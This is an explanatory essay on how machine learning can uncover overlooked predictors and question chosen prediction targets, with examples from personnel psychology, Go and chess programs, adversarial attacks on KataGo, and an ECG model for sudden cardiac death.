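# Whether machine learning can reveal relevant factors and outcomes that humans had not defined as correct

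## Predictors, targets and the standards behind them

In machine learning, a computer program works out from data how to do a task, instead of following rules written by a person. In the most common form, supervised learning, the data are past cases with known answers, and the program searches for a formula (a model) that reproduces those answers and also works on new cases. People decide what counts as the answer before the search begins, and usually they also decide what information the program gets. Researchers in fields as different as chess, cardiology and bail have claimed that machine learning revealed relevant factors people had overlooked, and even that it showed they had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Because people make these choices in advance, it is not obvious how a program could do either.

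### The parts of a prediction problem

The people who run a mail service want a spam filter to give their customers the mail they care about and none of the junk. That is the *goal*, the result people want, and no database contains it. Engineers can instead train a model on a record of who pressed the "report spam" button on which message. The button press is then the *target*, the recorded outcome that the model predicts as a stand-in for the goal. Each past message's value of the target, "reported" or "not reported", is its *label*. The *predictors* are the pieces of information the model uses to make its forecast, such as the words in the subject line, the sender's address and the number of links.

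A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot measure directly. The button press is an imperfect proxy for the goal. Some customers press the button on a shop newsletter they signed up for, because that is quicker than unsubscribing. Others never press it and delete their junk messages instead. A model that predicted every press correctly would reproduce both habits.

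Engineers often score such a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a random case with the outcome a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the model scores two reported messages at 0.9 and 0.4, and three unreported ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reported message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. This calculation uses only the model's scores and whether each message was reported, not what the customers wanted.

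In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) formalize how people construct a prediction target. The goal, Y\*, is something the dataset doesn't record, such as whether a person has long COVID. The dataset does record other outcomes, U, such as diagnostic codes or survey answers. People construct the target from these using a rule g, so that Y = g(U). The model f predicts Y from the predictors X.

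Engineers can train f by comparing its forecasts with the labels, and they can check it on cases they kept out of the training. They can do neither for g, because they would have to compare Y with Y\* case by case, and nobody recorded Y\*. Guo and colleagues therefore judge a target on two counts. Its *performance* is how accurately the predictors forecast it, which a computer can calculate. Its *relevance* is how faithfully it represents the goal, which they ask people who know the field to judge.

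A target's relevance can conflict with how well a model predicts it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors would most like a warning twelve hours before it sets in. The signs are sparse that early, so a model may predict it badly. Predicting sepsis six or three hours ahead is less relevant, but a model may do so reliably enough to help more patients, so the most relevant target is not always the best choice. People may also favour accuracy over relevance because only accuracy comes as a number. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, people with quick feedback on accuracy drifted towards less relevant targets that models predicted well.

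Many medical labels are less certain than they look. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, point out that a hospital's code for pneumonia may mean only that someone screened the patient for it. Acute kidney injury has two recent definitions, and a model that predicts one of them well is only as good as that definition. Professions deal with this by agreeing on a *reference standard*, a test or judgement that they accept as deciding the right answer. Such agreement gives g some authority but does not make it any easier to test with the same data.

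De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call the mismatch between goal and target the "construct gap" and studied it on a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse. Call workers have to decide whether a child is at risk and a social worker should visit. The deployed models predict only whether the authorities will end up placing the child in foster care, but many children at risk need a lesser intervention. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but that a model trained on placements missed.

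Their remedy is to train on the experts' decisions where the experts seem to agree, and on the recorded outcome elsewhere. This improved precision on the missed cases. But it assumes that experts who agree are right, when they may share a prejudice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that no one can validate this assumption from the observed data alone. The remedy therefore replaces one g with another that someone still has to justify.

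### Three kinds of finding

The most modest finding a model can produce is a *new predictor* of a target that everybody accepts. For example, messages sent at 4.10 in the morning might be unusually likely to draw a spam report, even though no engineer had considered the sending time. Labels are enough to check such a claim, provided they come from new cases, preferably from a different source, because a pattern can predict the target in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the question, such as which clinic took an image. Such a pattern is usually called a *shortcut*.

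Even a reliable pattern may be useless. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a model that forecasts hospital deaths from all the data up to the end of each stay. It could learn that patients die after their ventilators are turned off, and so score well without helping anyone. They also retell a case in which hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A model trained on those records learns that asthma is protective. That prediction is correct for patients who will get the same aggressive care, but using it to decide who needs the care could kill people.

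A model's results can also overturn a *rule of thumb* for reaching an agreed goal. For example, the mail engineers might have always blocked unknown senders who attach a file, then learned from the results that this rule stops more job applications than junk. They still agree on what mail is for, but they were wrong about how to achieve it. They can test the new belief by following it and counting how often they reach the goal. That works best where the goal itself is countable, as in a game with fixed rules.

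*Changing the target* is a bigger step, taken when the results suggest that another recorded outcome would serve the goal better. For example, "the customer never opened anything from this sender" might replace "the customer reported it". Labels cannot settle whether to make the change, because the dispute is over which labels to use. A model trained on customer reports will look worse when scored against unopened mail, and vice versa. Anyone proposing the change needs evidence from outside both sets of labels, or an argument about what the goal is.

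To say that machine learning reveals factors and outcomes that humans had not defined as correct might mean that the machine itself redefines what is correct, or that people redefine it using evidence from the machine. In the scheme of Guo and colleagues, ordinary supervised learning gives little support to the first, stronger reading. Training adjusts f to reduce its disagreement with the labels and leaves g as the engineers set it. Any departure from the labels counts as an error by the model, and a person has to examine the errors and consider whether the labels were wrong.

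Software can also search over possible targets. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier system, Exploratory Model Analysis, which tries every potential target in a dataset and presents them all to the user. But it mainly shows how well a model predicts each one, and by that measure alone the best target for a mail filter might be whether the message arrived on a weekday. The standard of relevance has to come from elsewhere. A program can apply such a standard, which blurs the line a little, but people chose it. The weaker reading requires less of the machine but is not trivial, because a profession that has used one measure for decades may need considerable evidence before it looks at another.

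### Meehl's comparison and the criterion problem

Psychologists were arguing about how to turn facts about a person into a forecast long before most people had heard of machine learning. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* discussed two methods: clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, and statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them without anyone using discretion.

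In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl date the earliest comparison they know of to 1928. The sociologist Burgess took 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 facts about each case were favourable. The extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compare this tally with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, slightly better than the tally's 76 per cent, but their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the tally. The psychiatrists also left out some doubtful cases, which was not possible with the tally.

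Sarbin's study of university freshmen, published in 1943, compared counsellors' forecasts of students' grades with those from an equation. The counsellors had test scores, questionnaires, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk who applied the equation had only each student's school rank and an aptitude score. For the men, the equation's forecasts correlated 0.45 with grades, compared with 0.35 for the counsellors' forecasts. For the women, both correlations were about 0.7.

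Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and the formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one. By the time of Grove and Meehl's review there were 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 64, the clinician was more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as a win only if it was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more.

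This evidence is about as lopsided as any in psychology, and it supports a claim about predicting a given target. Meehl remarked that nearly all his studies involved predicting one of three things: success in some kind of training, relapse into crime, or recovery from psychosis. De-Arteaga and colleagues object that research in this tradition typically treats the recorded outcome as if it captured the decision-maker's objective perfectly. The objection applies more strongly to letting the more accurate method make a hotline's decisions than to the comparisons themselves, because the experts in those comparisons were mostly trying to predict the same recorded outcome.

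The outcome in one of the studies was a subjective judgment. Wittman's 30-item scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy identified 90 per cent of the remissions, while the psychiatrists identified 52 per cent. However, the therapy staff decided at a meeting which patients had remitted. Grove and Meehl suspect that this helped the psychiatrists, because some of their expectations probably influenced the ratings. The scale's advantage therefore stands, but the ratings don't establish whether the patients were well.

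Personnel psychologists faced the question of how to choose a target early, because employers wanted help picking good workers and someone had to define what a good worker was. They call the target the *criterion*, and the difficulty of choosing one the *criterion problem*. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual, mentions an investigation that researchers abandoned because they could find no sound criterion. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992), a review covering 75 years of the issue, reports that most, if not all, of the field's pioneers addressed it.

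Psychologists made little progress on the criteria for validating tests, at least compared with their progress on the tests themselves. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) describes how they built ever better tests and statistics, then checked them against whatever measures were available, usually training grades or supervisors' ratings. Rains Wallace complained in 1965 that psychologists concentrated "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate".

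To show the dangers of inadequate measures of performance, the Council cites Captain John Jenkins's 1950 report on the Army Air Force's test battery from the Second World War. About 61 per cent of American air cadets had failed flight training between 1926 and 1935, and by the autumn of 1941 the Army planned for 30,000 new pilots a year. At full strength, more than 1,000 Army psychologists and assistants worked on the problem, and they revised the battery nine times in about three years. Psychologists still count the programme among their profession's triumphs, but a cadet who finishes flight training may not fight well in the air.

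Employers can validate a test against a criterion, such as a measure of job performance. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, argues that there is generally no "ultimate" criterion against which to validate the criterion itself. She quotes Wherry's 1957 verdict, "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully", and adds that a set of tests may do an employer little good if the criterion is poorly chosen, however well the tests predict it.

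Bechtoldt (1951) notes that where selection happens in stages, the criterion at one stage can serve as a predictor at the next. For example, an entrance test is used to predict a course grade, and the grade later helps to predict job performance. However many stages there are, somebody still has to choose the final measure of success.

The choice of target can change which factors a search for overlooked predictors finds. *An empirical examination of alternative measures of job performance* reports a study of sewing-machine operators in a garment factory, using six ability tests and five measures of job performance. The tests predicted performance weakly or not at all, and which ones predicted it depended on how the researchers measured performance and against what.

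The National Research Council's *The Development of Job Performance Measures* (1991) explains that most studies take the criterion as given and look for predictors, whereas the American military's Job Performance Measurement Project set out in the 1980s to build the criterion. Gottfredson counts at least 16 distinct types of measure in the project, from work samples to supervisors' overall ratings. Having all of them did not establish which was best, and she concludes that the choice ultimately depends on how highly the organisation values different kinds of performance. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, still lists the problem as unresolved and warns that a predictor may improve results in one part of an organisation while harming another.

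### A target that is harder to predict can be the better one

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of target can matter. Suppose a firm hires one in ten applicants as repair technicians and wants them to do good repair work over the years. It could train a model to predict either the grade at the end of the training course (target A) or an inspector's score for a sample of repairs after a year on the job (target B). The model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with A and 0.5 with B. The correlation with the firm's goal is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one.

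Write F for the forecast, T for the target and G for the goal, each in units of its own standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Split the goal into a part that moves with the target and a remainder e:

G = r(T,G) × T + e

Now assume that the forecast bears on the goal only through the target, so that F has no correlation with e. Then the correlations multiply:

r(F,G) = r(F,T) × r(T,G)

| | Target A: course grade | Target B: inspected repairs |
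|---|---|---|
| Forecast with target | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Target with goal | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Forecast with goal | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Gain in the goal from hiring the top tenth | 0.49 standard deviations | 0.70 standard deviations |

The last row uses the fact that the top tenth of a normal, bell-shaped distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Breeders and personnel psychologists call this number the selection intensity. Multiplying it by the correlation between forecast and goal gives the expected gain. An average technician in the chosen group would be better than about 76 per cent of all applicants if the firm had used B, and about 69 per cent if it had used A.

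Even a perfect forecast of the course grade (A) would reach only 1 × 0.4 = 0.40, the same as a mediocre forecast of the inspected repairs (B). But if the model's correlation with B fell below 0.35, the firm would do better to predict the course grade, which is the same trade-off as in the sepsis example.

This comparison depends mostly on the assumption about the remainder. Without it, the same figures allow the forecast's correlation with the goal to be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.93 for A and from −0.12 to 0.92 for B, so either target could be the better choice. The assumption sometimes fails. On the child-abuse hotline, a family's history of drug use may bear on the child's risk whether or not a foster placement follows, and the forecast then does better than the product suggests. For pneumonia patients with asthma, the forecast does worse than the product suggests, because asthma lowers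 the predicted risk of death but raises the need for care.

Suppose B is the goal plus random error, because inspectors are inconsistent. Then the forecast is related to B only through the goal, so its correlation with the goal is its correlation with B divided by B's correlation with the goal. This gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, for a gain of about 1.10 standard deviations. Gottfredson makes the related point that, given enough cases, unreliable criteria select the same predictors as reliable ones, so long as both measure the same thing. The same division for A gives 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, which is impossible for a correlation. The course grade therefore cannot be just a noisy measure of good repair work. The model must be forecasting something else that the grade reflects, perhaps skill at taking exams.

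Other assumptions can also fail. Many targets are yes-or-no events, which don't follow a bell curve, and a straight-line relation may bend among the top tenth, the only part the firm uses. The firm sees repairs only from people it hired, so its correlations may not hold for applicants in general. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier human decision determines whose outcomes can be recorded. Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome, as when a social worker's visit makes a child safer. The correlation between target and goal may weaken once people optimise the target.

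The hardest assumption to justify is that anyone knows the numbers in the table's second row, 0.4 and 0.8. The answer depends on them, but the firm would need a record of the goal to calculate them. It can calculate the 0.7 and the 0.5 from its own records, using a standard test on held-back cases.

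## Go and chess: good moves that experts had called mistakes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever encloses more of the board wins. As in other board games, the rules determine who won, and every game record includes the result. The target is therefore the same as the goal, unlike in the hiring firm's case, where nobody had recorded the goal.

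Experts can still be wrong about how to win. Nobody can calculate a game of Go or chess from the first move to the last, so players rely on *intermediate standards*, rules of thumb for judging positions before the game ends. Chess teachers count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six, so they advise against trading a queen for a knight and bishop. Go players learn proverbs and standard opening sequences. These standards are proxies for winning, and a program that plays enough games can reveal where they fail.

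### How self-play gives a position a probability

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself and uses the results as labels. A win counts as z = 1 and a loss as z = −1, and the final result becomes the label for positions that came up during the game. A neural network (the *value network*) then learns to predict z from the position s. If training minimises the squared error, the best possible prediction is the average result from that position:

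v(s) = E[z | s], and the probability of winning is (1 + v(s)) / 2

If the copies win 62 games out of 100 from some position, v is 0.24 and the probability of winning is 0.62. In chess a draw counts as 0, so v is an expected score. The program uses these estimates to look further ahead and choose better moves. This produces stronger games, which provide better labels.

If the copies win more often after giving up the queen in a certain kind of position, the estimate for that kind of position rises, even if the sacrifice goes against textbook advice. The procedure doesn't refer to the value of a queen, so the network can learn exceptions to rules of thumb that hold on average.

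The estimate assumes that both sides will play on as the program would. A position the program rates at 0.62 may be much less favorable for a person who can't find the follow-up moves.

### Move 37

Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that made Go players reconsider their standards. The company first trained it on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. AlphaGo had a value network and a *policy network* that proposed the next move.

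In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professional commentators at first thought this was a mistake, according to Envisioning's glossary entry *move 37*. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo, says on a Google Arts & Culture page that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

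AlphaGo therefore estimated both how likely an expert was to play a move and how likely the move was to lead to a win. It chose move 37 for its winning chances, even though it estimated that an expert would almost certainly not play it. The blogger katbailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's estimated value must have been very high to outweigh such a low probability. A program trained only to imitate experts would have had no reason to play it.

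AlphaGo won the game, but one win can't show which of its moves led to the victory. The next year, a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that within months this version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from the rules and games against itself. That loss is a better sign that human examples had been holding the programs back.

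### What professionals changed

The records of professional play support a milder claim than Ke Jie's statement, after his defeat, that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared.

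One opening that did return begins with Black on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. White answers on the 3-3 point of the opposite corner, one line closer to each edge. This reply was absent from professional play between 1992 and 2015 and reappeared once players had superhuman programs to study with. It remains rare, so the change in professional play is small.

Beheim also gives an example of how such standards arise. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised a particular eighth move as worse than the alternatives. The move was becoming more popular and had a respectable win rate, but professionals soon stopped playing it. He may have been right, since a raw win rate depends partly on who plays the move, but his colleagues seem to have given his opinion more weight than the results.

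Human standards in Go had also long been moving towards the machine's. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's increasingly often over the centuries, and the match rate rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became public. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the internal states of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later self-taught program, although it was not trained on any human games.

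The first two moves are a coarse measure, however, and professionals may have changed more in what they played next. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked at the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million decisions in all. They had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own best move in each position and estimate the win rate after that move and after the professional's. Their Decision Quality Index is

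DQI = 100% − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the professional's 52 per cent, the professional scores 97. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

The quality of moves improved comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose markedly. Novelty also jumped, even though the growing stock of old games makes it harder every year to play something new early in a game. In the regression by Shin and colleagues, novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves before superhuman AI. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, so novel moves were still worse on average, but by only 0.09 points.

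Gains of this size are small on a single move but add up. A player who loses 0.6 fewer points on each of their first 30 moves is about 18 points better off by move 60, if the opponent hasn't improved and the gains can simply be added together.

The professionals seem to have done more than memorise the machine's moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, which players could hardly have memorised, because 99 per cent of games have left every known sequence by move 21.

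The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) makes this more likely. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. However, the soldiers may also have had less time to practise. Shin and colleagues leave open whether more novelty led to better moves or both came from studying with the programs.

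The measure is also somewhat circular. KataGo scores the moves, and the professionals had been studying with similar programs, so part of the rise could come from players copying the programs' errors along with their good moves. This probably explains little of the rise, because these programs beat every human player, but the index measures agreement with a very good forecast of winning, not winning itself.

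### Concepts taken out of AlphaZero

A win probability doesn't show why a move is good, so players who want to learn from it have to work that out themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. Doctors face the same problem when a model finds a sign of disease they can't see.

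They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, because an idea that separates them is probably an advanced one. When AlphaZero looks ahead it compares many possible continuations. For each position Schut and colleagues took the line it preferred and some lines it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers z, at every step. They then searched for a direction v in that space such that

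v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line) at every step

while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible, so that most of them are zero. Such a v represents something that the preferred plan has more of. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) They called this a concept, and at this stage it had no name or description.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already known. To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

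To test for novelty, the researchers reconstructed each v from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and, separately, from its activity on grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left. The ideas that passed are missing from recorded human play as the network represents it, but a human may still have had them.

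In one chess puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed, which justifies a detour that conventional teaching would consider a waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, despite being three points down by the usual count of piece values. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

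Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried puzzles on three or four concepts each, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

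Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and a study of four players can't establish much more. Differences in puzzle difficulty may have affected the scores, and seeing AlphaZero's answers may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped show whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts or were just looking for stranger moves. The researchers ran that comparison only with the artificial student, which learned less from random positions. They also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores don't establish that the grandmasters would win more games. AlphaZero's moves are meant to be the best against a perfect opponent, and a person may do better with a plan that exploits an opponent's tiredness.

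### Positions that amateurs judge better

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a good reason not to treat a program's evaluation as the new reference standard, even if the program beats every human. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97 per cent of its games against a version searching 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, although 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat this opponent.

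Its main method is a *cyclic attack*. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo doesn't recognize the danger to the ring until it is too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. In these positions an ordinary club player's judgement can be better than KataGo's, and the result of the game proves it. The fixed goal of winning exposed errors in human principles, and it exposes errors in the machine's estimates too. A win probability is usually very strong evidence about a move, but playing the game out can still show that it was wrong.

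KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The repaired programs coped well with the old attacks, so the researchers trained new ones:

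| Repair | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | The last attacker from the race, with a small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | A newly trained attacker, with a long ring | 512 | 81% |

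Training the new attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. The rings all pose much the same problem to a human, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one ring to the next. More search and more training did make the attacks harder.

For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was causing the weakness. Cyclic attacks beat the new version too. The team now suspects that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. This is close to the problem of selective labels, because the program learns who wins from the positions its own play leads to and has few or no results from other positions.

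## An electrocardiogram sign of sudden cardiac death

A Go program can test a judgement by playing the game out, but a cardiologist has to wait and see what happens to the patient. Death is as clear an outcome as a lost game, but its cause is often unclear. In sudden cardiac death, a fault in the heart's electrical rhythm (an *arrhythmia*) typically stops the heart pumping blood, and the person may have seemed well until then. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict these deaths from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then used a second network to work out what the first had detected, and found a sign that they believe no cardiologist had described. They claim to have found a new predictor of an outcome that nobody disputes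 is worth predicting.

### Who gets a defibrillator

Surgeons can implant a defibrillator, a device that detects a deadly heart rhythm and stops it with an electric shock, but choosing the patients is difficult. In *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, Obermeyer (2025) told members of the US Congress that fatal arrhythmias kill more than 300,000 Americans a year without warning, while two-thirds of implanted defibrillators never fire. Each patient whose device never fires has had risky surgery, at a cost of up to $50,000, for no benefit.

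Doctors decide who should get an implanted defibrillator mainly by the *left ventricular ejection fraction*, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. They usually measure it by ultrasound. In *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, an emergency physician puts the usual range at 55 to 70 per cent. According to the review *Sudden Cardiac Death in Patients with Heart Disease and Preserved Systolic Function*, current recommendations are to implant a defibrillator if the fraction is 35 per cent or lower, or if the patient has already survived a cardiac arrest.

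Randomised trials support the use of this cut-off. *Risk Stratification for Sudden Cardiac Death*, an older review, reports that in seven trials the devices reduced deaths by an average of 28 per cent, or three percentage points. About 33 patients therefore needed an implant for each death prevented during the trials. The benefit was clearest in patients with the lowest ejection fractions.

However, ejection fraction measures pumping, and the deaths come from electrical faults. A weak heart often contains scar tissue that disrupts electrical signals, but a heart can pump well and still be prone to arrhythmia. *Left ventricular ejection fraction and myocardial fibrosis in sudden cardiac death* examined 716 victims who had had an ultrasound before they died. Only 15.4 per cent had an ejection fraction of 35 per cent or less, and 62.7 per cent had one of at least 50 per cent. Many other victims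 never had the test. *Risk Prediction for Sudden Cardiac Death in the General Population* estimates that up to half of sudden cardiac deaths are the first sign of any heart disease.

### Recordings, death certificates and a lockbox

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained more than 440,000 ECGs from one region of Sweden and linked each recording to death certificates. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that the ECGs came from roughly 180,000 patients. The main target was a certified sudden cardiac death within a year of the recording.

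The network was a standard 64-layer design, which Obermeyer told Scientific American had "nothing interesting about it". Sudden cardiac death followed only about one recording in 190, so the team trained the network on several related tasks at once. One was to predict sudden cardiac death among all patients. Another was to tell sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths among patients who died within a year, which should make the network less likely to learn only what a very ill person's ECG looks like. A third was to predict the ejection fraction of patients who had had an ultrasound.

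*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies to them in a *Peer Review File*, which describes how the team divided the Swedish data. They trained the network on 30 per cent, used a second 30 per cent to produce every result the referees saw, and left the other 40 per cent untouched in what they called a lockbox. Researchers who repeatedly test a model on the same held-back cases, and adjust it between tests, can end up fitting it to chance features of those cases. Obermeyer therefore told the editor that the team would retrain the network in exactly the same way on the first 60 per cent, freeze it, and only then open the lockbox.

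The referees thus reviewed different numbers from those in the published paper, which Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports:

| | Version the referees reviewed | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish test data | Second 30% sample | 40% lockbox |
| AUC for sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Share flagged as high-risk, Sweden | 1.8% | 2.2% |
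| Sudden cardiac death within a year, flagged group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Sudden cardiac death within a year, reduced ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| AUC for dangerous arrhythmias, United States | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC for arrhythmic cardiac arrest, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The lockbox held 119,541 usable recordings from 35,885 patients under 80. The model did better on these recordings than on the earlier sample, probably because it had twice as much training data. This improvement makes it unlikely that the team had tuned the model to its test cases. But the recordings came from the same Swedish region as the earlier sample, so testing on them could not reveal a shortcut that worked throughout it.

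The team based the cut-off for "high-risk" on the defibrillator trials. In the trials' control groups, where no one had a device, the median rate of sudden cardiac death was 4.9 per cent a year. If the model can find other people with at least that much risk, they might benefit from a device too.

### What the comparison with ejection fraction measures

In the published version, 86.1 per cent of the high-risk group were not known to have a reduced ejection fraction, but many of them had never had a heart ultrasound. By a rough count from the subgroup figures in the *Peer Review File*, the model in the earlier version flagged about 1,570 recordings. Of these, 19 per cent came from patients with a reduced ejection fraction, 28 per cent from patients whose measured fraction was above the cut-off, and 53 per cent from patients with no ejection fraction on record. Much of the model's advantage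 therefore came from far more people having ECGs than heart ultrasounds.

A stricter comparison includes only patients with a measured, normal ejection fraction. Among them, the published model identified a group whose rate of sudden cardiac death was 6.4 per cent a year, still higher than the 4.6 per cent among patients with a reduced fraction. The ECG therefore contains information about risk that the ultrasound misses.

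Even so, the model misses most deaths. In the earlier version, it flagged 20.4 per cent of the recordings that preceded a sudden cardiac death, compared with 18.1 per cent for reduced ejection fraction. The two flags partly overlapped, and the same subgroup figures imply that together they would have covered about 31 per cent. In the published version, 93 of every 100 flagged recordings were not followed by a sudden cardiac death within the year.

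Measuring ejection fraction by ultrasound still adds information to the ECG model. In the earlier version, patients with a reduced ejection fraction died suddenly more often than the model predicted. Patients with both a reduced fraction and a high-risk ECG had by far the worst survival, while those with only a reduced fraction did quite well.

### Three imperfect records of one outcome

A death certificate is only a doctor's opinion about what happened, and sometimes nobody saw the person die. Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the model, without retraining it, on two other kinds of record. When they presented the work before submitting it, a substantial minority of the audience worried about false positives and negatives in the certificates, but the results from Taiwan, where investigators had studied the cases in detail, reassured them. The three records have different weaknesses:

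| | Outcome recorded | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sudden cardiac death on the certificate | The stated cause may be wrong |
| United States | Ventricular fibrillation or tachycardia, the rhythms behind many of these deaths | Somebody has to be recording the heart at the time, and the rhythm may stop by itself |
| Taiwan | Cardiac arrest that investigators attributed to arrhythmia | All the patients had sought emergency care, and the researchers chose the ratio of cases to controls |

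In the published version, the riskiest 2.2 per cent of American ECGs had a 29.1 per cent yearly rate of these arrhythmias, compared with 3.8 per cent overall.

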